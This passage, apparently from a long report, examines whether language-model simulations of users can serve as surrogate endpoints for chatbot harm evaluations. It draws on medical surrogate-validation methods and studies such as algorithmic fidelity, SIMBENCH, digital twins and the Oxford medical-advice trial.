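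Their example is a trial of interferon in 190 people with macular degeneration, a disease that destroys central vision. They asked whether losing two lines on an eye chart by six months could stand in for losing three lines by one year. The early loss predicted the later one very well. Of those who had lost two lines at six months, 80% had lost three by one year, compared with 17% of the others. Interferon turned out to be harmful, by about the same amount on both measures.

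| Quantity | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Association between early and later loss, adjusted for treatment (odds ratio) | 18.5 | 8.9 to 38.8 |
| Proportion of treatment effect explained | 0.45 | −0.30 to 4.35 |
| Relative effect | 0.94 | 0.20 to 3.15 |

The trial was large enough to show that early loss of vision predicts later loss in a patient, but far too small to show how well a treatment's effect on early loss predicts its effect on later loss. With ten times as many patients and the same results, the interval for the relative effect would narrow to a useful range, 0.73 to 1.20. Validation studies of simulated users can have the same problem. A few hundred conversations may be enough to show that simulated and human reactions are correlated, but too few to show whether a change to the chatbot shifts both by similar amounts.

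### Patients under both treatments

Adjusting for the surrogate also raises a problem that a larger sample can't solve. Randomisation makes the drug and placebo groups alike at the start, but the surrogate is measured after treatment begins. If a drug suppresses most arrhythmias, the patients who still have them may be the ones with the worst hearts. It isn't fair to compare these patients with everyone who has arrhythmias on placebo, because a difference in deaths between the two groups may have nothing to do with the drug.

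In 2002 Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed a way around this called principal stratification. *Informed decision‐making* (Weir and Taylor, 2022) describes it in a review of methods for evaluating surrogates. The method groups patients by their pair of potential surrogate values, $S(0)$ on placebo and $S(1)$ on the drug. *Hard, harder, hardest* explains that the pair works like age or sex because treatment cannot change it, so the comparison of drug with placebo within each group is still randomised. If a surrogate is good, the drug has little or no effect on the outcome among patients whose surrogate value it would not change, and some effect among those whose value it would.

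Suppose the drug in the arrhythmia example never causes an arrhythmia, and arrhythmias cause the 5 points of extra risk. Then 60% of patients have no arrhythmia on either treatment, 10% have one on both, and 30% have one only on placebo. The drug adds 6 points of risk for the 70% whose arrhythmia status it doesn't change, which disqualifies arrhythmias as a surrogate. For the other 30%, preventing the arrhythmia removes 5 points of risk but the toxic effect adds 6, so even these patients end up slightly worse off.

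In a real trial, each patient receives one treatment, so researchers never see what the surrogate's value would have been under the other. They must estimate it using assumptions they can't fully check against the data. A simulated user can talk to both versions of a chatbot from the same starting point, which lets an evaluator see both surrogate values. The evaluator still can't observe the human outcomes under both versions.

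### Comparing many trials

Most of these difficulties come from trying to validate a surrogate with a single trial. A relative effect from one trial gives a line through one point and the origin, and researchers have to assume that the next drug will fall on that line. With data from many trials, they can test that assumption.

Freedman and colleagues mention an early example from cancer. A'Hern and colleagues collected trials of treatments for advanced breast cancer and compared the share of patients whose tumours disappeared with how long patients survived. Data of this kind can support a prediction of how much longer patients will live on a new treatment that makes more tumours disappear. Marc Buyse, Geert Molenberghs and colleagues turned the idea into a general method in 2000. For each trial $j$, the analyst estimates the treatment's effect on the surrogate, $\alpha_j$, and its effect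 on the outcome, $\beta_j$. Each trial becomes one point on a graph, and the analyst fits a line:

$$\beta_j=\lambda_0+\lambda_1\alpha_j+\varepsilon_j,\qquad R^2_{\text{trial}}=1-\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\varepsilon_j)}{\operatorname{Var}(\beta_j)}$$

The trial-level $R^2$ is the share of the variation in outcome effects that the surrogate effects account for. It ranges from 0, where a new trial's effect on the surrogate doesn't help predict its effect on the outcome, to 1, where every trial is on the line and the prediction is exact. A high value is evidence of trial-level surrogacy.

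In this invented example, each trial compares two established cancer drugs. The surrogate effect is the reduction in tumour growth at six months with one drug compared with the other, and the outcome effect is the corresponding reduction in deaths at two years, both in percentage points. The surrogate effects vary around zero with a standard deviation of 4 points. Each point of surrogate effect corresponds to a half-point reduction in deaths, and the outcome effects scatter around this linear relationship with a standard deviation of 1 point. The variance of the outcome effects is then $0.5^2\times4^2+1^2=5$. The scatter contributes 1 of the 5, so $R^2_{\text{trial}}$ is $1-1/5=0.80$.

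Weir and Taylor report that the German health-technology agency IQWiG treats a validation as highly reliable only if the lower end of the correlation's confidence interval is at least 0.85 (an $R^2$ of about 0.72). They also cite a review of 194 US authorisations of cancer drugs between 1992 and 2019 that relied on surrogates such as tumour shrinkage. The reviewers found no documented correlation between the surrogate and mortality for 61% of the authorisations, and a correlation of 0.7 or lower for 16%. Only 5% had a correlation of at least 0.85, and most of the rest had results that varied from one validation study to another. Drugs without a documented correlation may still prolong life, but nobody had shown that the surrogate could predict whether they do.

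Another weakness of any fixed cut-off for $R^2$ is that $R^2$ depends on which trials the analyst has. If the surrogate effects in the invented example had a standard deviation of 8 points instead of 4, $R^2_{\text{trial}}$ would rise to 0.94, even though the line and the scatter around it would be the same and predictions for a new drug would be no more precise.

Tomasz Burzykowski and Buyse proposed a more practical figure in 2006, the surrogate threshold effect. It is the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a real benefit with stated confidence, usually 95%. The analyst draws a prediction band around the line, wide enough to contain the true outcome effect in 95% of new trials. The threshold is the point where the lower edge of the band crosses zero. If the analyst knows the line exactly, the lower edge in the invented example is $0.5\alpha-1.96\times1$, which crosses zero at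 $\alpha=3.9$. A new drug would have to reduce tumour growth by about 4 points more than its comparator before doctors could be confident that it prevents any deaths. In practice the line is uncertain too, which raises the threshold. Lassere and colleagues' figure of 7.1 mm Hg for blood pressure and strokes is a surrogate threshold effect.

A new trial only estimates its drug's effect on the surrogate, so a careful reader wants the whole confidence interval to be above the threshold. An effect just above the threshold predicts some benefit, but it may be tiny. Payers care about the size of the benefit because surrogates tend to make treatments look better than they are. In a comparison of 185 trials that Weir and Taylor describe, 62% of those using surrogates reported a positive effect, compared with 37% of those using outcomes that matter to patients. The effects on surrogates were also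 28% to 48% larger on average. The two groups of trials tested different treatments, so researchers' choices of what to test may explain some of the gap.

### What noise does to the relation

Each point on the graph is an estimate, and chance moves it both sideways and up and down. Sideways errors flatten the line. A trial at the far right is there partly because its drug has a large effect on the surrogate and partly because it was lucky, and luck on the surrogate brings no extra survival. If surrogate effects truly vary across trials with variance $\sigma^2_\alpha$, and the estimates have error variance $\sigma^2_e$ independent of everything else, the analyst will on average find a slope of

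$$\lambda_1\times\frac{\sigma^2_\alpha}{\sigma^2_\alpha+\sigma^2_e}$$

Statisticians call this attenuation. In the invented example, a standard error of 3 points on each surrogate effect would multiply the slope by $16/(16+9)=0.64$, reducing the estimate from 0.5 to 0.32. Errors in the outcome effects add scatter but don't flatten the line. If those effects also had a standard error of 2 points, the observed $R^2$ would be 0.28 instead of the true 0.80. An analyst who didn't correct for these errors would put the surrogate threshold effect near 16 points instead of 4, and would probably discard a surrogate that works.

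Noise can also make the relation look stronger than it is, though. In a drug trial, the same patients supply the estimates of the drug's effect on the surrogate and on the outcome. If chance puts a few healthier patients in the drug group, both will look better there, which can produce an upward slope among drugs whose true effects are unrelated. The joint model that Buyse and colleagues first proposed separates the noise within trials from real differences between them. Weir and Taylor say that it proved computationally demanding and that a simpler two-stage version was preferable. Simulated users and real people form separate samples, so their random errors are independent and should only hide a relation when an evaluator plots simulated effects against human ones.

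Measurement noise causes a similar problem within a single trial. Freedman and colleagues note that a person's cholesterol varies substantially between measurements, and the cholestyramine analysis used only one measurement per man. Adjusting for a noisy reading accounts for only part of the effect that the true level would explain. Cholesterol could therefore have been a perfect surrogate in that trial and still have appeared to explain only part of the treatment's effect.

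### When one trial and many trials disagree

Unit-level surrogacy and trial-level surrogacy sound like the same property at two scales, but a surrogate can have either without the other.

Suppose every drug in a class lowers a surrogate and reduces inflammation in the same proportion. For every 10 points a drug lowers the surrogate, it lowers mortality by 1 point through the surrogate and by another point through reduced inflammation. The surrogate explains only half of the effect on mortality in each trial, so it fails the capture criterion. But a plot of the trials' effects on mortality against their effects on the surrogate is a straight line, so $R^2_{\text{trial}}$ is 1. The surrogate will predict new drugs' effects on mortality perfectly as long as they keep the same proportion.

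In two hypothetical trials, the drugs affect deaths only by preventing arrhythmias, and both cut the share of patients with arrhythmias by 30 percentage points. In one trial, the patients have fairly healthy hearts and an arrhythmia adds 5 points to the risk of death, so the drug lowers the death rate by 1.5 points. In the other, the patients are sicker and an arrhythmia adds 20 points, so the drug lowers the death rate by 6 points. Both trials satisfy the capture criterion, but the same effect on the surrogate produces very different effects on deaths. Across many such trials, the effect on the surrogate would poorly predict the effect on deaths, so $R^2_{\text{trial}}$ would be low.

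Decisions about new treatments need the trial-level relation because they depend on what a treatment's effect on the surrogate implies about its effect on the outcome. Advisers to NICE, the body that assesses treatments for England's health service, therefore warn against relying on an association between patients' surrogate values and their outcomes, especially one from a single trial. But the unit-level question still matters. In the inflammation example, we could anticipate the first drug that lowered the surrogate without changing inflammation if we understood how the drugs work, but not from the straight line alone.

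### Which treatments, and which patients?

Prentice's definition makes a surrogate valid only for the treatments under comparison. He wrote that blood pressure might be a valid surrogate for comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but is unlikely to be one for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Records of how much people smoke could help compare educational programmes against lung cancer, but would be useless for evaluating a pill meant to prevent it. He still hoped that evidence for one comparison would extend to closely related ones. For example, a definition of advanced breast cancer that worked for a standard screening programme might also work for variations on that programme.

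Trial-level evidence has the same limit. The line describes the drugs and patients in the collected trials, so researchers who apply it to a new drug assume comparability, meaning that the relation between surrogate and outcome is the same in the new study as in the old ones. Buyse and Molenberghs warn that even a formally validated surrogate is open to question when a new treatment works by a substantially different biological mechanism. The top level of the strictest evidence ranking that Weir and Taylor describe requires randomised trials in the same disease, at the same stage of treatment, with the same class of drug and the same kind of comparator, so even a strong correlation found in other settings may not qualify. *Predictions as Surrogates* (Ji, Lei and Zrnic, 2026), which uses AI models' predictions as surrogates, likewise assumes that the cases with known outcomes resemble those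 without.

Li and Wei (2026), in *SurroPilot*, argue that a surrogate that works in one subgroup of patients may perform poorly in another, and that most methods wrongly treat validity as a property of a whole population. They cite cancer studies in which the relation between surrogate and outcome varied with the tumour's molecular type. They connect the problem to the FDA's accelerated approvals, which rely on surrogates until further trials can confirm a benefit. The agency has withdrawn such approvals for 31 cancer drugs, 25 of them since 2020, and for nine non-cancer drugs. A withdrawal doesn't always mean that the surrogate was bad, since a company may also fail to finish the confirming trial.

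Statisticians are developing methods to identify the kinds of patient in whom a surrogate is strong enough to use, such as the procedure in *Assessing surrogate heterogeneity in real world data using meta-learners* (2026). These methods need data on both the surrogate and the outcome within each subgroup, and dividing a trial into smaller groups widens confidence intervals that were already too wide. In chatbot evaluations, a relation between simulated and human results that holds for adults on average could likewise fail for teenagers or for people in a mental-health crisis.

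## How well do language models reproduce human survey answers and experimental results?

Social scientists have often tested simulated participants against real ones in surveys and experiments. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) draws on a collection of 53 such comparisons. The tasks are usually simpler than a conversation, because a participant reads something and picks an answer. Failure on them is a bad sign for using simulated users to predict a chatbot's effect on people. Even if a model succeeds, its simulated users still need to be tested in conversation.

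### Algorithmic fidelity

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) introduced the idea of algorithmic fidelity in *Out of One, Many*. It is how closely a language model, given a description of a group of people, reproduces that group's pattern of ideas and attitudes. They argued that GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI, had learned many different biases from the many kinds of people whose writing it was trained on, and that the right description of a group could elicit that group's biases. Most discussions had treated a model's bias as a single flaw.

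They wrote a first-person backstory for each of thousands of real survey respondents, using the person's own answers about race, age, ideology, party and so on. GPT-3 then continued the text. When a backstory ended with "In 2016, I voted for", for instance, the researchers recorded how probable the model made each candidate's name. If $V$ is a vote and $B$ a backstory, the simulated result is

$$P(V)=\sum_B P(V\mid B)\,P(B)$$

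The model predicts how people with a given backstory vote, and the survey supplies the mix of backstories. Taking the backstories from a representative survey corrects for the fact that people who write on the internet are not typical of the public, but it does not correct any errors the model makes in predicting votes from backstories.

Argyle and colleagues proposed four criteria for fidelity but set no numerical thresholds. Readers should be unable to tell simulated answers from human ones, and should be able to infer the respondent's characteristics from an answer. Answers should follow naturally from the backstory given to the model. Taken together, they should show the same relationships between ideas, demographics and behaviour as human data.

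GPT-3 did well on the first criterion. The researchers asked it for four words describing Republicans or Democrats, then had 2,873 people judge its lists alongside lists by real respondents. The judges thought a human had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. They correctly guessed the writer's party for 52.8% of GPT-3's lists and 60.1% of the human lists, compared with 33% by chance.

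A second test compared simulated votes with the votes people reported to the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey. GPT-3 correctly predicted the reported votes of 85% to 89% of respondents, depending on the year. The overall simulated and reported vote shares were also fairly close.

| Share voting Republican | Survey respondents | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 40.4% | 39.1% |
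| 2016 | 47.7% | 43.2% |
| 2020 | 41.2% | 47.2% |

The simulation reproduced changes between elections less accurately. From 2016 to 2020, the Republican share fell by 6.5 points among respondents but rose by 4 points in the simulation. This was a hard test, because GPT-3's training data ended in 2019 and the 2020 backstories lacked two items that the earlier ones had. Still, the result shows that a simulation can estimate the share roughly correctly in each election but get the direction of change wrong.

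The individual predictions relied heavily on party loyalty. They were right for 97% of strong partisans, whose backstories make their votes nearly obvious. For independents, they were right 59% of the time in 2012, 62% in 2016 and 53% in 2020, which is about as accurate as random guessing. Argyle and colleagues point out that political scientists also find independents hard to predict, and they do not claim that the method can simulate a particular person.

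### Early doubts

Argyle and colleagues suggested that researchers could use a model with proven fidelity before collecting human data, or instead of collecting it. But in their most demanding test, GPT-3 predicted a person's answer to one question from their real answers to eleven others. The resulting associations between answers closely matched those in the survey.

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) tested models without giving them any human answers. The models filled in the whole 2016 questionnaire, seeing only their own earlier answers, and a classifier could then tell simulated questionnaires from human ones more than 99% of the time. The simulated answers could still be useful, since a classifier can exploit small regularities that wouldn't matter to most researchers. But the result does show that a model's success when given eleven real answers is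 weak evidence of how well it will do with none.

In a larger test in 2023, political scientists gave ChatGPT 3.5 the profiles of 7,530 respondents to the same election survey and asked it to rate groups such as Muslims, immigrants and Republicans from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Every simulated average was within one standard deviation of the human average. But the simulated answers varied much less than the human ones, and simulated partisans disliked their opponents more than real partisans did. The researchers then used regressions to relate the ratings to characteristics such as age, race and education. In the simulated data, 48% of the coefficients differed significantly from their human counterparts, and about a third of those had the opposite sign.

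Too little variation in simulated answers can badly mislead researchers who use them to plan a study. The number of people needed to detect an effect $\delta$, when answers have standard deviation $\sigma$, is proportional to $(\sigma/\delta)^2$. For a change in hostility between the parties, the human data gave an effect of 7.8 points and a standard deviation of 31.4, so $(\sigma/\delta)^2$ is about 16. ChatGPT's answers gave an effect of 12.5 points and a standard deviation of 16.1, which makes it about 1.7. A researcher who trusted the simulation would recruit roughly a tenth of the people needed.

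The results also depended on the wording of the prompt, and the same prompt gave different answers in April and July 2023 because OpenAI had updated the model. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) examines four other choices researchers make: the model, its randomness or reasoning effort, how much detail the persona includes, and how the model answers on the scale. A researcher who tries many combinations and reports the one closest to the human data will overstate how well the method would work where there are no human data for comparison.

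Adding information to the persona can make simulated answers match real ones much better. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a simulation of the European Social Survey in which the median correlation between simulated and real country averages was −0.03 when the model did not know the country and 0.52 when it did. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) tested a fast and a slow way of simulating participants with a newer model, GPT-5.4. The fast way was at least as good as the slow one, but both still diverged meaningfully from the human samples.

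### Predicting the results of experiments

In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could predict how people's answers change when researchers change what they are shown, which none of the tests above measured. They collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 476 treatment effects and 105,165 participants. They gave GPT-4 the material that participants in each condition had seen and had it simulate their answers. They then calculated each simulated treatment effect by subtracting the average simulated answer in one condition from the average in another.

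The simulated effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85 and were at least as accurate as human forecasters' predictions. This is the strongest evidence that language models can predict treatment effects in people.

GPT-4 might have memorised the published results. A 2026 version of the study in *Nature*, *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, tested this by separately analysing experiments that had not been published or posted before GPT-4's training data ended. The correlation remained high for those experiments. This largely rules out that GPT-4 recalled particular results, but it may still have relied on similar experiments in its training data. If so, it would do worse on an unfamiliar treatment, such as a new kind of chatbot memory.

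The *Nature* version also reports that GPT-4 systematically overestimated the size of effects. This can happen even when the correlation is high. If every simulated effect were exactly three times the real one, the correlation would be 1. An evaluator would still correctly identify the most effective of several warnings, but could easily misjudge whether a warning prevents enough harm to be worth using.

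The researchers then examined 15 megastudies, large experiments that test many interventions at once, with 606 effects in total. The correlations were lower, though still comparable to pooled forecasts by experts. One possible reason is that recognising which topics and treatments tend to produce large effects helps a model across 70 unrelated experiments, but helps less when the treatments all aim at the same result. Two releases of a chatbot are probably more like two interventions in a megastudy than like two unrelated experiments, so the lower correlations may be the better guide for evaluators.

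Results were weaker when Cui and colleagues simulated a broader set of 156 psychology and management experiments. Hullman and colleagues report that these simulations reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but the correlation between simulated and human effect sizes was only about 0.5. The simulations also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where the human studies had found none.

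Suppose a company simulates 100 changes to a chatbot, of which 20 really affect users. At Cui and colleagues' highest rates, the simulation would find significant effects for about 16 of those 20 changes and 66 of the 80 that have no effect. Only about a fifth of the significant results would be real, roughly the same proportion as among all 100 changes, so a significant result would not make a change any more likely to have a real effect. This is the worst case, since the rates vary between models and some of the original studies may have had too few participants to detect real effects. Even so, it is a good reason not to count a significant simulated effect as a finding.

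Cui and colleagues' models did worse on interactions, where the size of an effect depends on the kind of person or the circumstances, than on main effects. According to *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, GPT-4 reproduced 46% to 63% of interactions and 73% to 81% of main effects. Evaluators are testing for an interaction when they ask whether a chatbot harms teenagers more than adults.

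That paper also compares models on one experiment, in which 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. About half saw the headlines with an AI-generated label such as "Inaccurate" or "Somewhat Accurate". The researchers simulated each rating with three models and ran the same analysis on the human and simulated data.

| | People | GPT-5.2 | Gemma 2 (9B) | Llama 3.2 (3B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
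| Effect of seeing labels (partial $\eta^2$) | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.168 |
| Extra points for headlines from one's own political side over the other side's | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.18 | about 0 |
| Correlation with how human ratings shifted | | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.72 |

The labels changed the ratings of all three models, as they did for people. Measured by partial $\eta^2$, Llama, a very small model, exaggerated the effect more than fiftyfold. Its ratings also showed no effect of political loyalty, but its shifts across headlines, political groups and labels still had a correlation of 0.72 with the human ones. The exaggeration may partly reflect the measure. Partial $\eta^2$ compares the variation due to the labels with the variation left unexplained, so a model whose answers vary too little will score too high even if the labels move its average by the right amount. GPT-5.2 came close to the human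 results on all three rows, which is encouraging, but this is only one experiment and the model may not do as well on others.

These were all survey experiments or studies with similar outcomes. Field experiments observe what people do in ordinary life, which is closer to the human outcomes that matter for harm. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, propose using language models to predict the results of these experiments. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes a test in which GPT-4 chose between possible outcomes for 319 published field experiments and was right about 78% of the time. It did worse on studies about gender and on studies outside the West. Because the experiments had already been published, memorisation is harder to rule out here than in the *Nature* study. GPT-4 could also choose the right outcome without knowing how large the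 effect was.

### The spread of answers

A simulation can predict an average effect well and still misrepresent how people differ. On a five-point scale, a group in which everyone answers 3 has the same average as a group split evenly between 1 and 5. In harm evaluations, the people at the extremes often matter most.

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, built a benchmark to measure whether models predict the whole distribution of answers. It combines 20 datasets, covering moral dilemmas, risky choices, personality tests and opinion surveys from more than 130 countries. The score compares the model's prediction $Q$ with the human distribution $P$ and with $U$, a uniform guess that gives each option the same share:

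$$S=100\left(1-\frac{\text{TVD}(P,Q)}{\text{TVD}(P,U)}\right)$$

TVD, the total variation distance, is the share of answers that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose 70% of people answer yes and 30% no. The uniform guess is off by 20 points. A model that predicts 62% yes is off by 8 points and scores 60. A model that predicts 90% yes scores 0, even though it knows which answer is more popular. (The benchmark itself divides by an average distance for each dataset, to avoid dividing by zero when people split evenly.)

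The best of 45 models, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Most scored below 20, and ten did worse than the uniform guess. Models were better at predicting stated opinions than choices, such as whether to take a gamble. They were especially bad at predicting people's answers on tests of Machiavellianism and belief in conspiracies, where even the best models often scored below zero. Hu and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to make models behave well also make the models worse at imitating people who behave badly. Difficulty imitating such people is a serious weakness for harm evaluations, which need simulated users who are manipulative, deluded or hostile.

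The same training, which turns a raw language model into an assistant by rewarding good answers, seems to cause a more general problem because it teaches the model to concentrate on one answer. Hu and colleagues compared 13 pairs of models before and after such training. On questions where people mostly agree, training improved the score by up to 40 points. The gain shrank as human answers became more varied, and on the most divisive questions training made the predictions worse.

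Developers have released much stronger models since Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025. Scores on the benchmark rose with model size and, across eight models, correlated at 0.94 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Current models would therefore probably score above 40.8. But giving a model more time to reason did not clearly help (Claude's score fell from 40.8 to 39.5), so not every advance in AI will raise scores.

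Training models on human responses is a more direct remedy. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. On studies not used in training, this improved the match with the distribution of human responses by 36%. The result is one of the better reasons to expect progress, but the method needs large amounts of human data from studies that resemble the new one, and no comparable archive exists for harms that researchers cannot ethically cause.

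### Digital twins

Some researchers aim to simulate particular people using digital twins, which are language models that receive a person's interview or earlier survey answers and predict what that person would say next. Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 people in depth and built a digital twin of each. Toubia and colleagues built digital twins of 2,058 people from their earlier survey answers.

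People don't always give the same answer twice, so Park's and Toubia's teams both compared each twin's accuracy with the person's own consistency. According to Hullman and colleagues, Park's agents predicted answers to a large American survey 85% as accurately as the participants repeated their own answers two weeks later. The corresponding figure for Toubia's twins was 88%, on behavioural economics experiments.

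However, a twin can score this well without using any information about the individual. Suppose 80% of people answer yes to a question, and 90% give the same answer when asked again. A twin that says yes for everyone is right 80% of the time, so its score is $80/90$, or 89%. Its answers wouldn't correlate with people's answers, because they never vary. Real twins vary their answers, and Park and colleagues measured correlation as well as accuracy. But the 85% score alone doesn't show how much an interview improves on predicting the most common answer.

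Later tests were less favourable. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compares twins with their human counterparts across a series of preregistered studies and describes five systematic distortions. In September 2026, Gupta reported in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* on a new study in which twins did not replicate the views of the people they were modelled on.

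An evaluator may not need accurate twins to predict the average effect of a new chatbot, if errors about individuals cancel out. Accurate twins also would not guarantee a correct treatment effect. Because opinions are mostly stable, a twin might predict nearly all of a person's opinions from their earlier answers. It could still be wrong about how a week with a flattering chatbot would change those opinions, because the earlier answers contain little information about how the person changes.

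### Differences between groups

An average can also hide errors about groups. Suppose a companion chatbot raises wellbeing by 1 point for the 90% of its users who are adults and lowers it by 5 points for the 10% who are teenagers. The average effect is a gain of 0.4 points. A simulation in which every user gains 0.4 points would get the average right but miss the harm to teenagers.

In the *SIMBENCH* tests, all five leading models predicted answers less accurately for specific groups than for the general population. The score fell by 9.9 points for groups defined by how religious they are and 5.0 for political groups, but only 1.5 for age groups and 1.2 for men or women. Hu and colleagues chose the questions where groups' answers differed most, so the drop would probably be smaller on typical questions.

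Models may describe a group inaccurately, or they may describe its typical member well but leave out everyone else. Wang and colleagues, among others, criticize this second error. An evaluator who asks for a hundred simulated teenagers may get roughly the same teenager a hundred times. The large sample would make the result look precise without including the range of people found among a hundred real teenagers.

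Language models also distort attitudes *towards* groups. In *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues compared how 193 people and five open models rated 50 identity groups. The models rated historically marginalised groups, such as Black, gay and transgender women, more negatively than people did, and rated privileged groups more positively. The distance between human and simulated ratings was 1.5 to 2 times a baseline for variation within the human data. Accuracy was also unequal, and all five models fell short of the researchers' standard for equal treatment across groups defined by disability, race, nationality, language and social class.

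Patients who misunderstand their hospital discharge instructions may take the wrong medicine, and hospitals could use simulated patients to find confusing passages. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models' Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries*, tested this with four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. They recruited 99 people online and asked them to imagine being the patient, read three of four discharge summaries and answer ten questions about each one. Eight questions were about information such as the diagnosis and medicines, and two were about how clear or difficult the summary seemed.

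The models matched people better on information than on perceptions. For perceptions among people without a college degree, each model's most common answer was on average 1.1 to 1.6 points away from the human group's most common answer, where the largest possible distance was 4. Two random halves of the same human group differed by only 0.4. The models also chose "I don't know" and "Not provided" too rarely. On the long, difficult summary, 23% of people's answers about clarity and difficulty were among the less favourable options C and D. In a separate check with a single persona, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose either option, even after reasoning about how the person would respond, so a hospital that relied on them would have missed the readers who found the summary unclear or difficult.

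Ma and colleagues also conclude that all four models simulated the information answers of college graduates better than those of less educated people. This holds for the most common answers, where the gap was 0.03 to 0.19 points. When the researchers compared all the answers, two of the four models matched the less educated group slightly better. With about 50 people in each group, the study is too small to settle the question. Its participants were also themselves standing in for patients who had just left hospital with a new diagnosis.

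### How much of the optimism is justified?

Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues argued in a 2025 position paper that simulation with language models is a promising research method. That July, Stanford (2025) reported that Anthis thought rough methods had already produced promising results and that another year of work could bring substantial improvements.

Models often predict the direction of average effects and can rank those effects about as well as human forecasters. In market research, *Answering the persona, not the person* describes a method that simulated 57 surveys about personal-care products and ranked the products by how likely people were to buy them. Its ranking was about 90% as reliable as a repeat of the human survey would be. A company choosing which of 50 ideas to test on people could reasonably start with such a ranking.

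Language models have improved unevenly since then. GPT-5.2 matched the size of a human treatment effect in the headline experiment, and training models on past experiments improves their predictions. But the 2026 tests of GPT-5.4, digital twins and simulated patients still found substantial errors.

Anthis also hopes that simulations will let social science keep pace with changes in technology and society. The evidence for this is much weaker. GPT-3 got the direction of change wrong in the first election after its training data ended, and the experiments that GPT-4 had not seen still used familiar survey methods.

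### Which results bear on a surrogate?

To serve as surrogates, simulated users have to predict treatment effects, so only some of this evidence directly supports using them that way. The simulated votes in Argyle and colleagues' study, the *SIMBENCH* scores and the discharge-summary answers all measure responses under one condition. They can reveal that a simulation leaves out certain people, but a good score does not show that the simulation would predict the effect of a change. The twin studies mostly test individual answers, although Park and Toubia also checked whether twins and their human counterparts replicated the same experimental effects.

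Hewitt and colleagues' comparison comes closest to the many-trials method for validating surrogates in medicine. Its correlation of 0.85 falls short of the German health-technology agency's standard for a highly reliable surrogate, which requires the lower end of the confidence interval to reach 0.85. The correlation in Cui and colleagues' experiments, about 0.5, is well below that cut-off.

Even a much higher correlation would not make these experiments comparable to chatbot use. The Americans in Hewitt and colleagues' archive answered questions after seeing researchers' material, whereas a chatbot's users have a conversation that responds to them. The outcomes also differ, since a participant who tells a survey that a headline seems accurate may never share it, vote because of it or be harmed by it.

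## Do simulated users talk to AI systems the way real users do?

Chatbot users decide what to tell the chatbot, when to stop, and how much of its advice to believe. Researchers at Oxford tested how much these decisions matter by running the same medical task with people and with simulated patients.

### The Oxford medical-advice study

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, studied whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, for conditions ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and agreed on the right level of care for each, from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain each scenario's symptoms.

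The researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults and randomly assigned them to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they would normally use at home (mostly search engines and health websites). Each participant imagined being the patient in one or two scenarios, and each group gave 600 responses.

The researchers also tested the models without people. They gave each model the full scenario and asked for the answers directly. They then ran simulated conversations in which GPT-4o played the patient, with instructions to act as if it had no medical knowledge and to describe the case in everyday words. They ran ten of these conversations for each of the 30 model-scenario pairs.

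| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| People using their usual sources | 47% | no significant difference from people using the models |

People who consulted a chatbot were worse at naming a relevant condition than people who didn't. The models' scores on exam questions would not have predicted this. The researchers tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on these questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

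The simulated patients would have misled a developer about whether the chatbots helped. Comparing their 60.7% rate with the 47% rate among people who used their usual sources suggests a benefit of about 14 points. But in the randomised trial with real people, the chatbots lowered the rate by at least 12 points.

The simulated patients were also too alike. In 26 of the 30 pairs, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose a wrong one. The ten conversations in each pair used the same model, instructions and written case, whereas the real participants differed in age, education and experience with chatbots.

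Bean and colleagues then checked whether people did better in the scenarios where simulated patients did better. For the level of care, the regression slopes were 0.33 for GPT-4o, 0.31 for Llama 3 and 0.20 for Command R+. A slope of 0.33 means human accuracy rose by 3.3 points for every 10-point rise in simulated accuracy. For naming conditions, the slopes were between −0.17 and −0.01, so simulated accuracy did not help predict where people would struggle.

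The simulated patients could have separated hard scenarios from easy ones despite the low slopes for the level of care. Suppose 30% of people choose correctly wherever simulated patients score 0%, and 60% do wherever simulated patients score 100%. The slope is only 0.3, but the simulation has separated the hard scenarios from the easy ones perfectly. If the published ranges around the slopes are ordinary 95% confidence intervals, they imply correlations of about 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4 for the three models. Ten scenarios per model are too few to estimate a correlation precisely, but the simulated results probably gave some information about which scenarios people would get wrong, while greatly exaggerating the differences between scenarios.

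### Where the real conversations broke down

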